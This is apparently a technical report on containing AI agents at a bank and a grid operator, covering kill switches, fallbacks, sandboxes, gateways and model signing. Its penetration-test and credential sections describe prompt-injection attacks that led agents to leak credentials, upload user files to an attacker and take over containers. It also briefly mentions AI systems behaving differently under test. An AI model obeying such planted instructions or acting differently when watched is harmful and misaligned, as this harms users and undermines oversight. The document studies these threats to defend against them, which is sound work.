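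Some faults escape even a full test. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the industrial control equipment maker Yokogawa, adds a term for faults that remain throughout a system's life. Suppose quarterly drills catch 90% of the switch's hidden faults and the bank uses the agent for five years. The faults the drills catch contribute 0.0225 to the failure probability and the rest contribute 0.05, for a total of about 0.073. Drilling twice as often would lower the total only to 0.061, while drills that caught 95% of the faults would lower it to 0.049.

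The formula fits software less well than valves because it assumes that faults appear at random and at a steady rate, as they might in ageing hardware. A programming error may exist from the first day but cause a failure only with a particular input, and a quarterly drill that never uses that input will not find it. New faults tend to follow changes, such as an update, a new server or the departure of the one engineer who knew the procedure. The bank should therefore run a drill after every significant change as well as every quarter. The figure of 0.2 faults a year will also be a guess until the bank has several years of drill records.

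Neither formula covers an attacker who disables the switch just before taking over the agent, or an AI system that behaves differently under test.

### How many banks are ready

Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 230 employees of US banks whose assets ranged from less than $1 billion to more than $50 billion. When asked what their institution was least prepared for in an AI incident, 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols and 37.83% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators. The claim that 72% of banks lack kill switches adds these two figures together, but the survey supports a weaker conclusion.

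Even the 34% does not show how many banks lack a kill switch, because a bank could have a working one and still consider it the weakest part of its plans, or have none and worry more about reporting. Corporate Compliance Insights more accurately describes kill switches and reporting as the two areas where respondents felt least prepared, with about 72% naming one or the other.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports on a second survey, of 459 security and compliance professionals, by the software company Kiteworks. It found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The survey was not specific to banks and, like Wolters Kluwer's, came from a company with something to sell. But its question was more useful because it specified a tested shutdown, so the 79% should include any bank that has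 bought a kill switch but never run a drill.

### The June 2026 suspension

An organisation can also lose its AI when somebody else stops it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. Two days later, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon gave US officials a report on how to get around the safeguards.

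Accounts of the next day differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A source familiar with the company described the same deadline to Fortune (2026). But an official said that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. The written order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

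The order to cut off foreign nationals took effect immediately and covered even those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that every user lost access because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. A provider can suspend one group of users only if it already knows who belongs to the group.

About four hours and 40 minutes passed between the written order and the loss of access. Some of that time may have been spent on talks with the administration, so it doesn't measure how fast Anthropic's switch works. But if the bank had to wait that long for an outside company to stop its payment agent, the agent would release almost $17 million.

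The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after it disappeared. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than those who used Anthropic's own services.

When Fable 5 was switched off, automated work froze partway through and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions failed while new requests quietly went to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The cloud services that offered Fable 5 lost it at the same time, so buying it through two of them would not have helped. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome had to abandon one development project because the older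 models were much less accurate at it.

The case shows how suddenly a model can disappear, and for how long, better than it shows how the loss would affect an essential service. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), Gartner judged the immediate effect on organisations to be limited, because they had had Fable 5 for only three days. A utility that had relied on the model for a year would have had far more to replace.

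### Choosing a fallback

Meghji, a former FDIC official who now runs an AI company, writes in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that stopping AI in the middle of payments without a fallback is itself an operational incident. He suggests that boards ask what happens in the first hour after someone notices abnormal behaviour. The Reserve Bank of India's draft also calls for a fallback, but each bank still has to determine how much work its fallback can handle.

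Suppose a clerk needs four minutes to repair a payment by hand. Keeping up with the agent's 1,800 an hour would take 120 clerks. If the bank has 20, they can repair 300 an hour, and the other 1,500 pile up. The clerks can keep up with the urgent payments only if those are no more than a sixth of the total. After an eight-hour stop, the bank would have 12,000 payments waiting, worth $24 million.

An older model could do much of the work. According to Mondaq, older models are often good enough for business processes and less likely to attract a shutdown order, and Anthropic's other models did stay available in June. The bank should test the older model on past failed payments before an outage. Even 299 correct repairs in a row would only support an error rate below 1%, which could still mean 18 wrong payments an hour at full speed. It would be safer for the older model to prepare the corrections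 and for clerks to check and release them. If each check takes one minute, 20 clerks could handle 1,200 payments an hour, though the bank would have to watch for clerks who approve everything.

Gartner advises customers to choose the replacement model according to the risk of each task rather than accept the provider's automatic choice. A replacement might use tools differently or refuse different requests. Tasks that cannot tolerate such differences should pause or "fail back" to people. For the grid operator, an unannounced change of model could be worse than an outage, because controllers might trust the new model's proposals as much as the old one's.

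Using a second provider protects against the failure of one company, but not always against a government order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to offer its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners. A European bank with contracts at both companies could therefore have had neither company's newest model. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* describes foreign banks looking for more providers after the June order. Switching to a Chinese model would avoid an American export order, but a US bank that did so should expect questions from examiners, who have reportedly been asking about AI developed in China.

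The grid operator's best fallback is probably a simpler forecasting program on its own computers, using recent load, the weather and the day of the week. It would be less accurate than the assistant in unusual conditions, but no provider could withdraw it. Controllers would have to plan their own switching, as they did before they had the assistant. The operator should plan for weeks of this. In a control room with eight-hour shifts, a suspension as long as June's would last about 57 shifts, and a plan that depends on overtime might fail within the first ten.

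Manual fallbacks also depend on skills that people may lose without practice. The bank could send clerks a small share of failed payments every week and track their speed and errors. If the clerks took six minutes per payment instead of four, the bank's manual capacity would fall from 300 payments an hour to 200. The grid operator could have each controller work one shift a month without the assistant.

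### Restarting

Before the payment agent restarts, the bank should know what went wrong, reproduce the fault in a test copy, and confirm that the repaired version handles it correctly there. Staff should also have accounted for every payment, confirmed that the model and its settings are the approved ones, and run a new drill on the kill switch. If nobody can find the cause, the agent can still prepare corrections for clerks to release, but it should not release payments itself.

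A hosted model may have changed while it was unavailable. Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If the grid assistant's model returned in this way, the operator should repeat the original acceptance tests before showing controllers any proposals.

The payment agent can then return in stages. Limited to five payments a minute, it releases 300 in an hour. If clerks check them all and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, provided those payments resemble the usual mix. That isn't enough to justify full speed, so the bank should check several thousand payments before it removes the limit.

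The backlog will create pressure to run the agent faster. At 30 payments a minute, it only keeps up with new arrivals. At 45, it would clear the 12,000 waiting payments in a little over 13 hours, but it would also send out $90,000 a minute instead of $60,000, just when the bank has least reason to trust it. A better plan is to give the urgent payments to clerks and let the agent work through the rest at night, when fewer new ones arrive.

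## Building and testing a sandbox

An engineer confining the bank's payment agent should first list every file, network address, credential and tool it needs. The agent's runtime needs its own program, its settings and a little temporary storage. It also needs two network addresses, one for the inference server and one for the tool gateway, and a single credential to identify itself to the gateway. The agent's four tools look up a failed payment, look up the customer, correct a field and release the payment.

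Many agents also have a tool that runs commands or code they have written. The payment agent doesn't need one, and leaving it out makes the sandbox much easier to build, because an attacker who hijacks the agent then has four narrow tools to misuse instead of a whole computer.

Files need more care. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a folder of program code can expose passwords and private keys that developers left there, and suggests copying in only the files the agent needs. The engineer can check her list of files by running the agent in a test copy for a month and recording what it uses. An agent may open a file just because it is there, so she should question each item before allowing it.

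### Isolation options

Isolation options differ mainly in how much the confined program shares with the computer it runs on, called the host. The kernel matters most because every program depends on it for files, memory and network connections. An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared kernel may be able to take over the host and everything else running on it.

| Option | How it confines the agent | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
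|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The operating system refuses it certain files and connections | Kernel | Very little |
| Container | It gets its own view of files, programs and network | Kernel | Careful setup |
| User-space kernel | A substitute kernel handles most of its requests | A small part of the real kernel | Slow file handling |
| Small virtual machine | It runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel | Processor and the software that runs virtual machines | Start-up time, another kernel to update |
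| Separate hardware | It has a physical machine to itself | Network and administrators' accounts | A whole machine |
| Disconnected network | No cable or radio link leads out | Nothing electronic | People must carry data in and out |

Restricted processes suit very short tasks. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one designed to start in under ten milliseconds, and argues that containers and virtual machines can be excessive for a job that lasts 50 milliseconds. Containers are more common, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them.

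gVisor, a widely used user-space kernel, reduces that risk at a price that depends on the work. According to Anthropic, pure calculation runs at almost full speed, while programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured gVisor in a healthcare company's deployment and found that it added two to five milliseconds to each new network connection, when inference took 500 to 3,000. The payment agent also spends most of its time on inference and opens few files. If each repair needed ten connections, gVisor would add at most 50 milliseconds.

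Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. The bank could therefore give every payment a fresh machine and delete it afterwards, so that nothing hidden in one payment could stay behind to affect the next. At 30 payments a minute, starting the machines would take a total of less than four seconds each minute.

A product's type is a poor guide to how well it isolates. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products with default settings: three based on small virtual machines, one on a user-space kernel and one on a container. They counted how many of 14 kernel features, each linked to a known family of attacks, a confined program could reach. It could reach five with the user-space kernel, 11 with the container, and seven, 11 and 12 with the virtual machines, so one virtual machine did slightly worse than the container.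 A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. They also leave out attacks between customers of the same cloud, which the bank would have to consider separately.

The products differed even more in how quickly they adopted new versions of the isolation software inside them. The developers of that software usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public, but the lag in the products ranged from zero to at least 471 days. One hosted service did not reveal which version it ran. Another product's isolation software had no published flaws, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat as missing evidence because hardly anyone had looked for them.

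Stronger isolation can also hide the agent's activity from the bank's security team. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an office assistant that worked inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside the machine, so administrators had to collect logs afterwards instead of watching live. In the first version, the whole assistant was also unusable if the machine failed to start. *ClawLess* (2026) adds that a hardware boundary hinders tasks that involve the host. The payment agent has no such tasks, so either gVisor or a small virtual machine would suit it, provided its logs go to a system outside the sandbox.

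### Outbound traffic

A sandbox should block all outbound traffic by default and allow only the addresses on the engineer's list. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a container with no network connection of its own. The container can communicate only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved requests and logs them. If a hijacked agent tried to send customer records to a website that wasn't on the list, the proxy would block the request.

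The block has to cover every route. If an operator restricts only the web browser, an attacker can use email or a messaging tool instead. Pirch and colleagues found that only one of the four agents they studied filtered its traffic throughout.

A hostile program can also get around a list of approved names. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic relies on the name the program gives for its destination, and that name can be false. Where the data is sensitive, the proxy therefore needs to decrypt and inspect the traffic, which means more certificates to manage.

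Data can leak even through a genuine, approved destination. Anthropic's office assistant needed access to Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder, containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, could make the assistant upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address allows the use of every function available there, and changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own credential.

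The bank could make the same mistake with its cloud host's storage service, because the host's other customers may use the same address. The agent doesn't need that service, so the bank should leave it off the list. If another agent did need it, the proxy would have to check whose account each request was for.

### Credentials

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt looked like routine setup steps but included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards inside the model look for instructions that the user didn't intend, but here the user had entered them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file access and outbound traffic would have prevented the leak.

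If the credentials had been outside the sandbox, the agent would have had none to send. In the usual method, the agent makes a request without a password and the proxy adds the password on the way out. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that the financial technology company Rogo is building an analyst agent on a service that works this way. *Tracekit Box*, which presents a competing design, claims that none of the existing sandboxes it reviews keeps credentials outside while still letting the agent use them. But Red Hat says that one of those sandboxes, Nvidia's OpenShell, does this for calls to the model. A buyer should ask which credentials a product keeps out, since a password for the model is worth less to a thief than one for the payment system.

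The payment agent needs only a pass that lasts ten minutes and that only the gateway accepts. The gateway holds the login to the payment system. This also helps with the kill switch, because once the bank revokes the pass, the gateway can reject it at once, without waiting for the revocation to reach other systems.

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. A hijacked agent can still send the gateway a payment request, and the gateway will add the credential if it accepts the request. The gateway therefore needs rules that can filter out improper payments.

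### The tool gateway

A list of permitted tools is too crude for this job because it doesn't limit how the agent uses them. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool for sending money that takes a recipient and an amount. If the gateway checks only that the agent may use the tool, the agent can send any amount to anyone. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) makes the same point about an agent that manages servers. The command that sets the number of running copies of a program is usually routine, but setting that number to zero stops the program.

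The gateway should receive each request as separate fields, such as the agent's identity, the tool, the payment number, the recipient's account and the amount, and check them against fixed rules. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), each rule is a small program that allows or rejects the request based on its contents and the current records, without using a language model. The first rejection ends the check, and the agent receives the reason.

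If one of those small programs crashes, that system lets the request through to avoid blocking legitimate work. A payment gateway should block the request instead, because a payment released by mistake may be impossible to reverse.

Limiting the amount of each payment would achieve little by itself. With a $10,000 limit, a hijacked agent working at its usual speed could still send out $300,000 a minute, five times the normal flow. A better rule is to compare each release with the bank's own record of the failed payment. The gateway refuses the release if the customer or amount differs from that record, or if the payment has already been released.

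Besides matching the account holder's name, the gateway can require that the customer has paid the account before. All other payments go to a clerk. If the rules send clerks more than the sixth of payments they can handle, the bank will have to hire more clerks, slow the agent down or loosen a rule.

The complete set of permissions is short enough to fit in a table.

| Resource | The agent may | The agent may not |
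|---|---|---|
| Failed payments | Read the one it is repairing | Browse or export the queue |
| Customer records | Read the name and past payees of that payment's customer | Search for other customers |
| Payment details | Propose a new bank code or account number | Change the amount, the customer or the date |
| Release | Release each payment once, up to $10,000, to a matching account the customer has paid before | Release anything else |
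| Network | Reach the inference server and the gateway | Reach any other address |
| Credentials | Hold a ten-minute pass to the gateway | Hold a login to the payment system |
| Files | Read its own program and use temporary storage | Keep files after a payment is finished |
| Controls | Nothing | Change its permissions, its logs or the kill switch |

If the agent only proposes corrections, the kill switch can stop it halfway through a repair and leave the original details in place. *Sandlock* can hold back a program's changes to files until somebody accepts or discards them. The gateway could do the same with the agent's corrections, keeping them in a draft and applying them only when it approves the release.

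The gateway also has to prevent changes after the check. In the simulation by Gong and colleagues, the software that coordinated the agent caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired authority and missing approvals. The 20 attacks that got past it used outdated policies, hidden instructions, repeated requests, or a switch of recipient or payment route after the check. The separate gateway's single-use permissions stopped all 20. The bank's payment system should verify each permission again before accepting a release, and enforce its own $10,000 limit in case someone bypasses the gateway.

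Text that the tools return also needs checking, because a stranger can write instructions for the agent in a payment's reference field. The gateway can leave out fields the agent doesn't need, limit the length of the rest and label them as quoted data. The model may still follow a hidden instruction, but it can act only within the limits in the table.

### Network zones and one-way links

Infrastructure operators have long separated their equipment into network zones. In the Purdue model, a common scheme, levels 0 and 1 contain the sensors, motors and local controllers, level 2 contains the systems that supervise one process, level 3 contains those that supervise a site, and levels 4 and 5 are business networks. Firewalls between the levels allow only approved connections, so an intruder on an office computer has no direct route to an electrical switch.

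CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels. The grid assistant fits this pattern because the operator reaches the hosted model through the business network. The simpler fallback forecasting program could run at level 3, where it would keep working if the operator cut every outside connection.

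The assistant still needs measurements from the control network, and the safest way to deliver them is a one-way link. The hardware version, a data diode, has a transmitter on the control side, a receiver on the business side and no equipment for sending data back. It is safer than a firewall, which an administrator can open by mistake, because no software error can make the receiver transmit. DataFlowX, a security vendor, reads CISA's guidance as endorsing one-way transfers and a staging area where the operator can audit the data before the AI receives it.

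The receiver on a one-way link cannot ask for a lost message again. If a measurement goes missing, the assistant may treat an old value as current and propose a switching action for a network that has since changed. The sender should number and time-stamp each message. When there is a gap, the assistant's software should withdraw its proposals until fresh data arrives.

The exported data is sensitive too. CISA warns that attackers could use a central collection of operational data to plan more precise damage. The grid operator should send only what the assistant needs, such as loads, line temperatures and switch positions, and withhold passwords and the settings of protective equipment.

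Advice can still reach the control network through the human controller. The assistant should therefore appear on a separate screen, and the controller should enter each action by hand. The control system should also have fixed rules, called interlocks, that refuse dangerous actions no matter who suggested them, such as closing a switch onto a line marked as under repair. Interlocks serve the same purpose as the bank's gateway. If a developer later adds a button that sends approved proposals straight to the control system, the assistant is no longer advice-only and the operator needs a new safety assessment.

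### Two penetration tests

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025, both on commercial products whose code is not public.

The first agent helped programmers find and fix bugs in their code. The testers had its source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and they attacked a copy separate from the live service. They hid instructions in a bug report so that the agent received them but a person reading the report on screen saw nothing unusual. The developers had limited the agent to a list of approved commands, but some of those could start other programs. The testers used them to take control of the container, which could make outbound connections and had access to storage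 that held other customers' code.

The second system let users design and publish their own agents. The testers acted as ordinary users. When they asked an agent for code that would give them remote control of its container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also run code through a debugging page without involving the model. The container did not restrict outbound connections, and it held certificates and internal addresses that could have helped an attacker extend the attack. Files from earlier sessions remained in storage, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

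The first system's developers had relied on user approval, reasoning that a user who labelled a fault report for the agent consented to "any and all actions" it took. Approval is weak protection when users can't see the instructions, and weaker still when they are asked repeatedly. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of its requests for permission. The developers had also assumed that their existing cloud security was sufficient, but the monitoring missed the attack because the attack came from a trusted internal service.

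Eykholt and colleagues report that both systems they tested ran code with excessive privileges and open outbound access. Two systems are too few to show that misconfiguration is the most common fault in agent sandboxes, and some of what they found, such as the reliance on approved commands, was a design error that no setting would have corrected. Other evidence points in a similar direction but is inconclusive. Pirch and colleagues found that operating agents safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration, and Anthropic reports that its established isolation software worked while a proxy it had written itself failed. None of these studies counted faults across a representative group of systems. An operator still has good reason to check the settings first, because doing so takes little effort and would have revealed errors described in both test reports.

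### Testing the sandbox

The bank should first compare the sandbox's actual configuration with the permissions table. A program can read the live settings every night, including the agent's user account, the folders it can open, the network rules and the gateway's limits, and report any difference. The program has to inspect every part of the running system. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one product filtered requests to the kernel from 32 of its threads, or lines of execution, but not from its main thread. Checking only the main thread would have missed the filters on the others.

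Settings show what the sandbox ought to do, so testers also have to try it. They should use the agent's own account inside the sandbox to try to connect to the two approved addresses and to a selection of forbidden ones, such as a public website, the email server, the contracts archive and the payment system itself. They need to test the approved addresses because a sandbox with a broken network would pass every test where the connection should fail. Testers can try only some of the forbidden addresses, so the bank also needs the settings check.

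They should test the gateway in the same way, with requests just inside and just outside each limit. A release of $10,000 should succeed and one of $10,001 should go to a clerk. The testers should try to change an amount, release a payment twice and switch the recipient after approval. They should also turn off the program that evaluates the rules and confirm that the gateway then refuses everything. If a test produces no clear result, the bank should record the test as inconclusive and rerun it, since counting it as a pass would hide a gap.

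Counting refusals in normal operation is also useful, because a payment agent that is refused 20 times in a row may be confused or hijacked. The gateway should suspend the agent after an agreed number of refusals. It should also give the agent only brief reasons for each refusal and keep the full explanation in the log. In IBM's first test, the agent's replies gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed, which would help an attacker improve the next attempt.

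Marked data can reveal routes that nobody thought to test. The bank creates a fictitious customer with a distinctive name and account number, and places the record where the agent could reach it only by exceeding its permissions. If the name appears in the proxy's log or outside the bank, data has leaked. After discussing its working attack prompt in an internal chat that some of its agents read, Anthropic added a marker to the conversation so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text. A search for the exact text will miss data that someone has encoded or reworded, so the bank should also plant a false password that sets off an alarm when anyone tries to use it. If neither check detects anything, that is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because an attacker may not have found the planted data.

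The grid operator's tests need more caution. Engineers can disconnect the one-way link from the live control network and try to send a harmless message back through it. They can also check that the business network has no other route into the control network, such as a forgotten maintenance connection. In the training simulator, they can stop the measurements and see whether the assistant's proposals disappear. They can then have the assistant propose closing a switch onto a line under repair. The interlock should block this even if the controller approves it.

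Both organisations should repeat the tests after every change to the model, the tools, the network or the isolation software. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests recording a fingerprint of each tool's description when the operator approves it, so that later changes show up. The bank needs to retest even when its system hasn't changed, because researchers may have found a flaw in the version it runs. Checking that version against the developer's latest release every month would keep the bank from falling more than a year behind, as some products in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study did.

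## Signing a model and checking its origin

A sandbox confines whatever model the bank loads into it, even the wrong one. Suppose the payment agent's model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. The bank tested one set of weights and needs to know that its server is about to load the same set. Engineers can't tell by reading the weights. *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says that malicious code in a model becomes apparent only when the model runs.

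### Hashes and signatures

A file's hash is a short fingerprint of its contents. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 letters and digits whether the file holds one word or 140 GB. The same file always gives the same hash, any change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

A hash alone is better at detecting accidental changes to a model than deliberate ones. If a developer publishes a model and its hash on the same website, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

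RSA, an older signature method, shows the principle with small numbers. The developer picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and publishes their product, 22, together with a second number, 3. These form the public key. From the two primes, the developer also works out a private key, 7. Suppose the file's hash is 4:

- To sign it, the developer raises 4 to the 7th power (16,384), divides by 22 and keeps the remainder, 16. The signature is 16.
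- To check it, the bank raises 16 to the 3rd power (4,096) and divides by 22. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

If an intruder alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. Forging a new signature takes the private key, and working that out means finding the two primes. This is easy for 22, but real RSA keys use a product more than 600 digits long, which no existing computer can factor in a practical time. Newer methods use different mathematics but still use a private and a public key. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on checking machine-learning files, describes the usual order, in which the software hashes the content and then signs the short hash instead of the huge file.

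### From a folder of files to a running model

A released model is a folder. The weights usually fill many files, and beside them are settings, a tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces that the model can process) and often a template that arranges the instructions and the user's text. The developer and the bank divide the work:

1. The developer's signing program lists every file with its hash.
2. It signs the list with the private key.
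3. The developer publishes the signed list beside the model.
4. Before loading the model, the bank's server checks the signature on the list, hashes its own copy of every file and compares the results. A missing, altered or extra file counts as a failure.
5. If anything fails, the server refuses to load the model and the agent does not start.
6. The server records the time, the model's name and version, the signer, the hash of the list and the result, in a log that the agent cannot change.

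Hashing 140 GB takes 70 seconds if the disk can supply 2 GB a second. If the agent is restarting, 35 failed payments arrive in that time. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed 140 GB downloads on a rented server whose disk handled about 0.13 GB a second. A plain download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, while rereading it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

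Hashing during the download adds almost no time, but it can't catch a later change to the stored copy. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking after the download and ideally again just before loading. The second check takes extra time, which is a good reason for the bank to keep the model on fast storage. Even then, another program on the same machine could alter the files between the check and the loading. Kliukovkin also warns that, on the platform he studied, the check does not run again when only the model's own program restarts. The bank should make the model folder read-only and repeat the check at every start.

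Kliukovkin argues that the server should refuse to load a model when the hash is wrong, when the signature is missing, when it can't obtain the trusted keys, or when the checking program crashes. A missing signature has to count because an attacker who controls the storage can delete it. Some systems offer a mode that reports a failure and loads the model anyway. He accepts this for a limited time while a company introduces signing, but says it provides no guarantee of integrity. Strict refusal lets the same attacker keep the agent from starting, but for the bank, a queue of held payments is better than an agent of unknown origin releasing them.

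An attacker could reinstall an old version of the model with a known fault, and the check would pass because that version's signature is still valid. Kliukovkin's remedy is a policy that specifies which model and version the server should accept, as well as which signer. The bank can go further and approve a single list hash for the payment agent, so that the server rejects every other version, including newer ones that nobody has tested.

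The list must also include every file that affects behaviour. Many organisations sign the weights but treat templates and settings as ordinary text that staff may edit. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through those unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents this attack.

Finally, the bank has to check whose signature it is. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security altered an open model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose such a model, because it would either fail the check or be traceable to the person who altered it. That works only if the bank states in advance which signer it expects, since an impostor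 can make a valid signature under the misspelled name.

### The OpenSSF specification and Sigstore

Companies had signed software for decades, but each had to work out for itself how to sign a folder of enormous model files. OpenSSF's working group on AI set out to create a common format. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free signing tools in April 2025. Two months later the format became a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), explained in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). OMS puts the file list and its signature in a separate file, so it works with any kind of model and doesn't change the model's own files. One command signs a folder and another verifies it.

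OMS lets the signer choose between an ordinary key pair, a company certificate and Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore removes the need to guard a private key for years:

1. The developer, or the automated training system, logs in with an existing account.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key and expires within minutes.
3. The signing program signs the model's file list and discards the key.
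4. Sigstore enters the signature and the certificate in a public log.

The log is meant to expose misuse. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, it helps prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. But somebody at the company has to watch the log, because Sigstore will record improper signatures too. Sigstore also moves the risk from the key to the developer's account, since a thief who takes over the login can sign models until somebody notices.

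A public log may not suit a bank that wants to keep its model development private, so OMS also supports private copies of Sigstore. For networks with no internet access, Kliukovkin's design uses ordinary keys or certificates. The grid operator's fallback forecasting program, which runs beside the control systems, would need this option.

Some companies already sign their models, but adoption is narrow. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the signature covers settings and tokenizers as well as weights. IBM signs its Granite models. Google tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Kaggle would sign each model during upload under the uploader's identity and show visitors a "signed" status. OpenSSF calls this an experiment, and visitors who rely on the status are trusting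 Kaggle to have checked the signature.

The tools are still at an early stage. IBM's *Signature verification* calls model signing experimental and warns of changes that could break existing set-ups. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), an October release of the main software, is labelled "alpha", a programmers' term for an early version. A bank that builds its loading process on this software should test each update before installing it.

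Signature checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin found that enforcing signature checks when a company loads a model is still largely manual work. He has proposed building enforcement into KServe, a widely used program for running models, but the project was still reviewing the design in mid-2026. Red Hat ships an add-on that can check models on the servers an administrator selects. Until such checks are automatic, many signed models will run on servers that don't verify their signatures.

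The people who run model-sharing sites could change this. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signing on Hugging Face, on Maven and PyPI, which distribute software packages, and on DockerHub, which distributes containers. They emphasised that the sites' managers and infrastructure are important for signing. Kaggle's experiment followed the same logic, since developers who upload a model would get a signature without extra work.

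### The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance

CoSAI, whose members include Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Anthropic, published its guidance on 18 November 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). The guidance treats every signature as a claim by a named party. The claim may be that the files are unchanged, that the developer made the model in a certain way, or that the model has some property, such as a test score. The buyer decides which parties to believe about which claims.

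Developers should sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. CoSAI suggests signing at the end of training and again at release. It also describes three maturity levels. At the lowest, a signature shows who released a model and that the files are intact. At the middle level, signatures link a model to the models and data it came from. At the highest, signed records describe how the developer made and tested the model, and software automatically accepts or rejects the model under the buyer's policy. The payment agent needs at least the lowest level from its developer, and the middle level for any changes the bank makes.

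CoSAI overstates two benefits of signing. It says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but that is true only for buyers who check the signature, and the distributor could still supply an old signed version. CoSAI also says that signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence. A court seems unlikely to agree, because a signature on a faulty model proves who released it, which could help the customer's case.

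### Build records and bills of materials

A signature protects a model only from the moment of signing. In the attack on the American software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into a product before the company signed it, and customers received a harmful update with a valid signature. The intruders did not need to steal the signing key, although CoSAI mentions SolarWinds as an example of leaked keys.

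A build attestation is a signed record of how a developer made something. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what the record should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the contents as the identity of the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of all the inputs. For a model, the inputs would be the training program, the data sets and any earlier model the developer started from. SLSA writes the record in a format called in-toto, which ties a claim to the hashes of particular files. OMS also uses in-toto, so the same software can handle both.

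SLSA grades builds from level 1, where a record of the build exists, to level 3, where the build service is hard to tamper with. The current version has no level 4, though some descriptions still mention one. Level 3 makes the record much harder to falsify, but an accurate record can still describe training on bad data. The record also covers only the build. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that neither SLSA nor Sigstore shows which site distributed the files to the customer.

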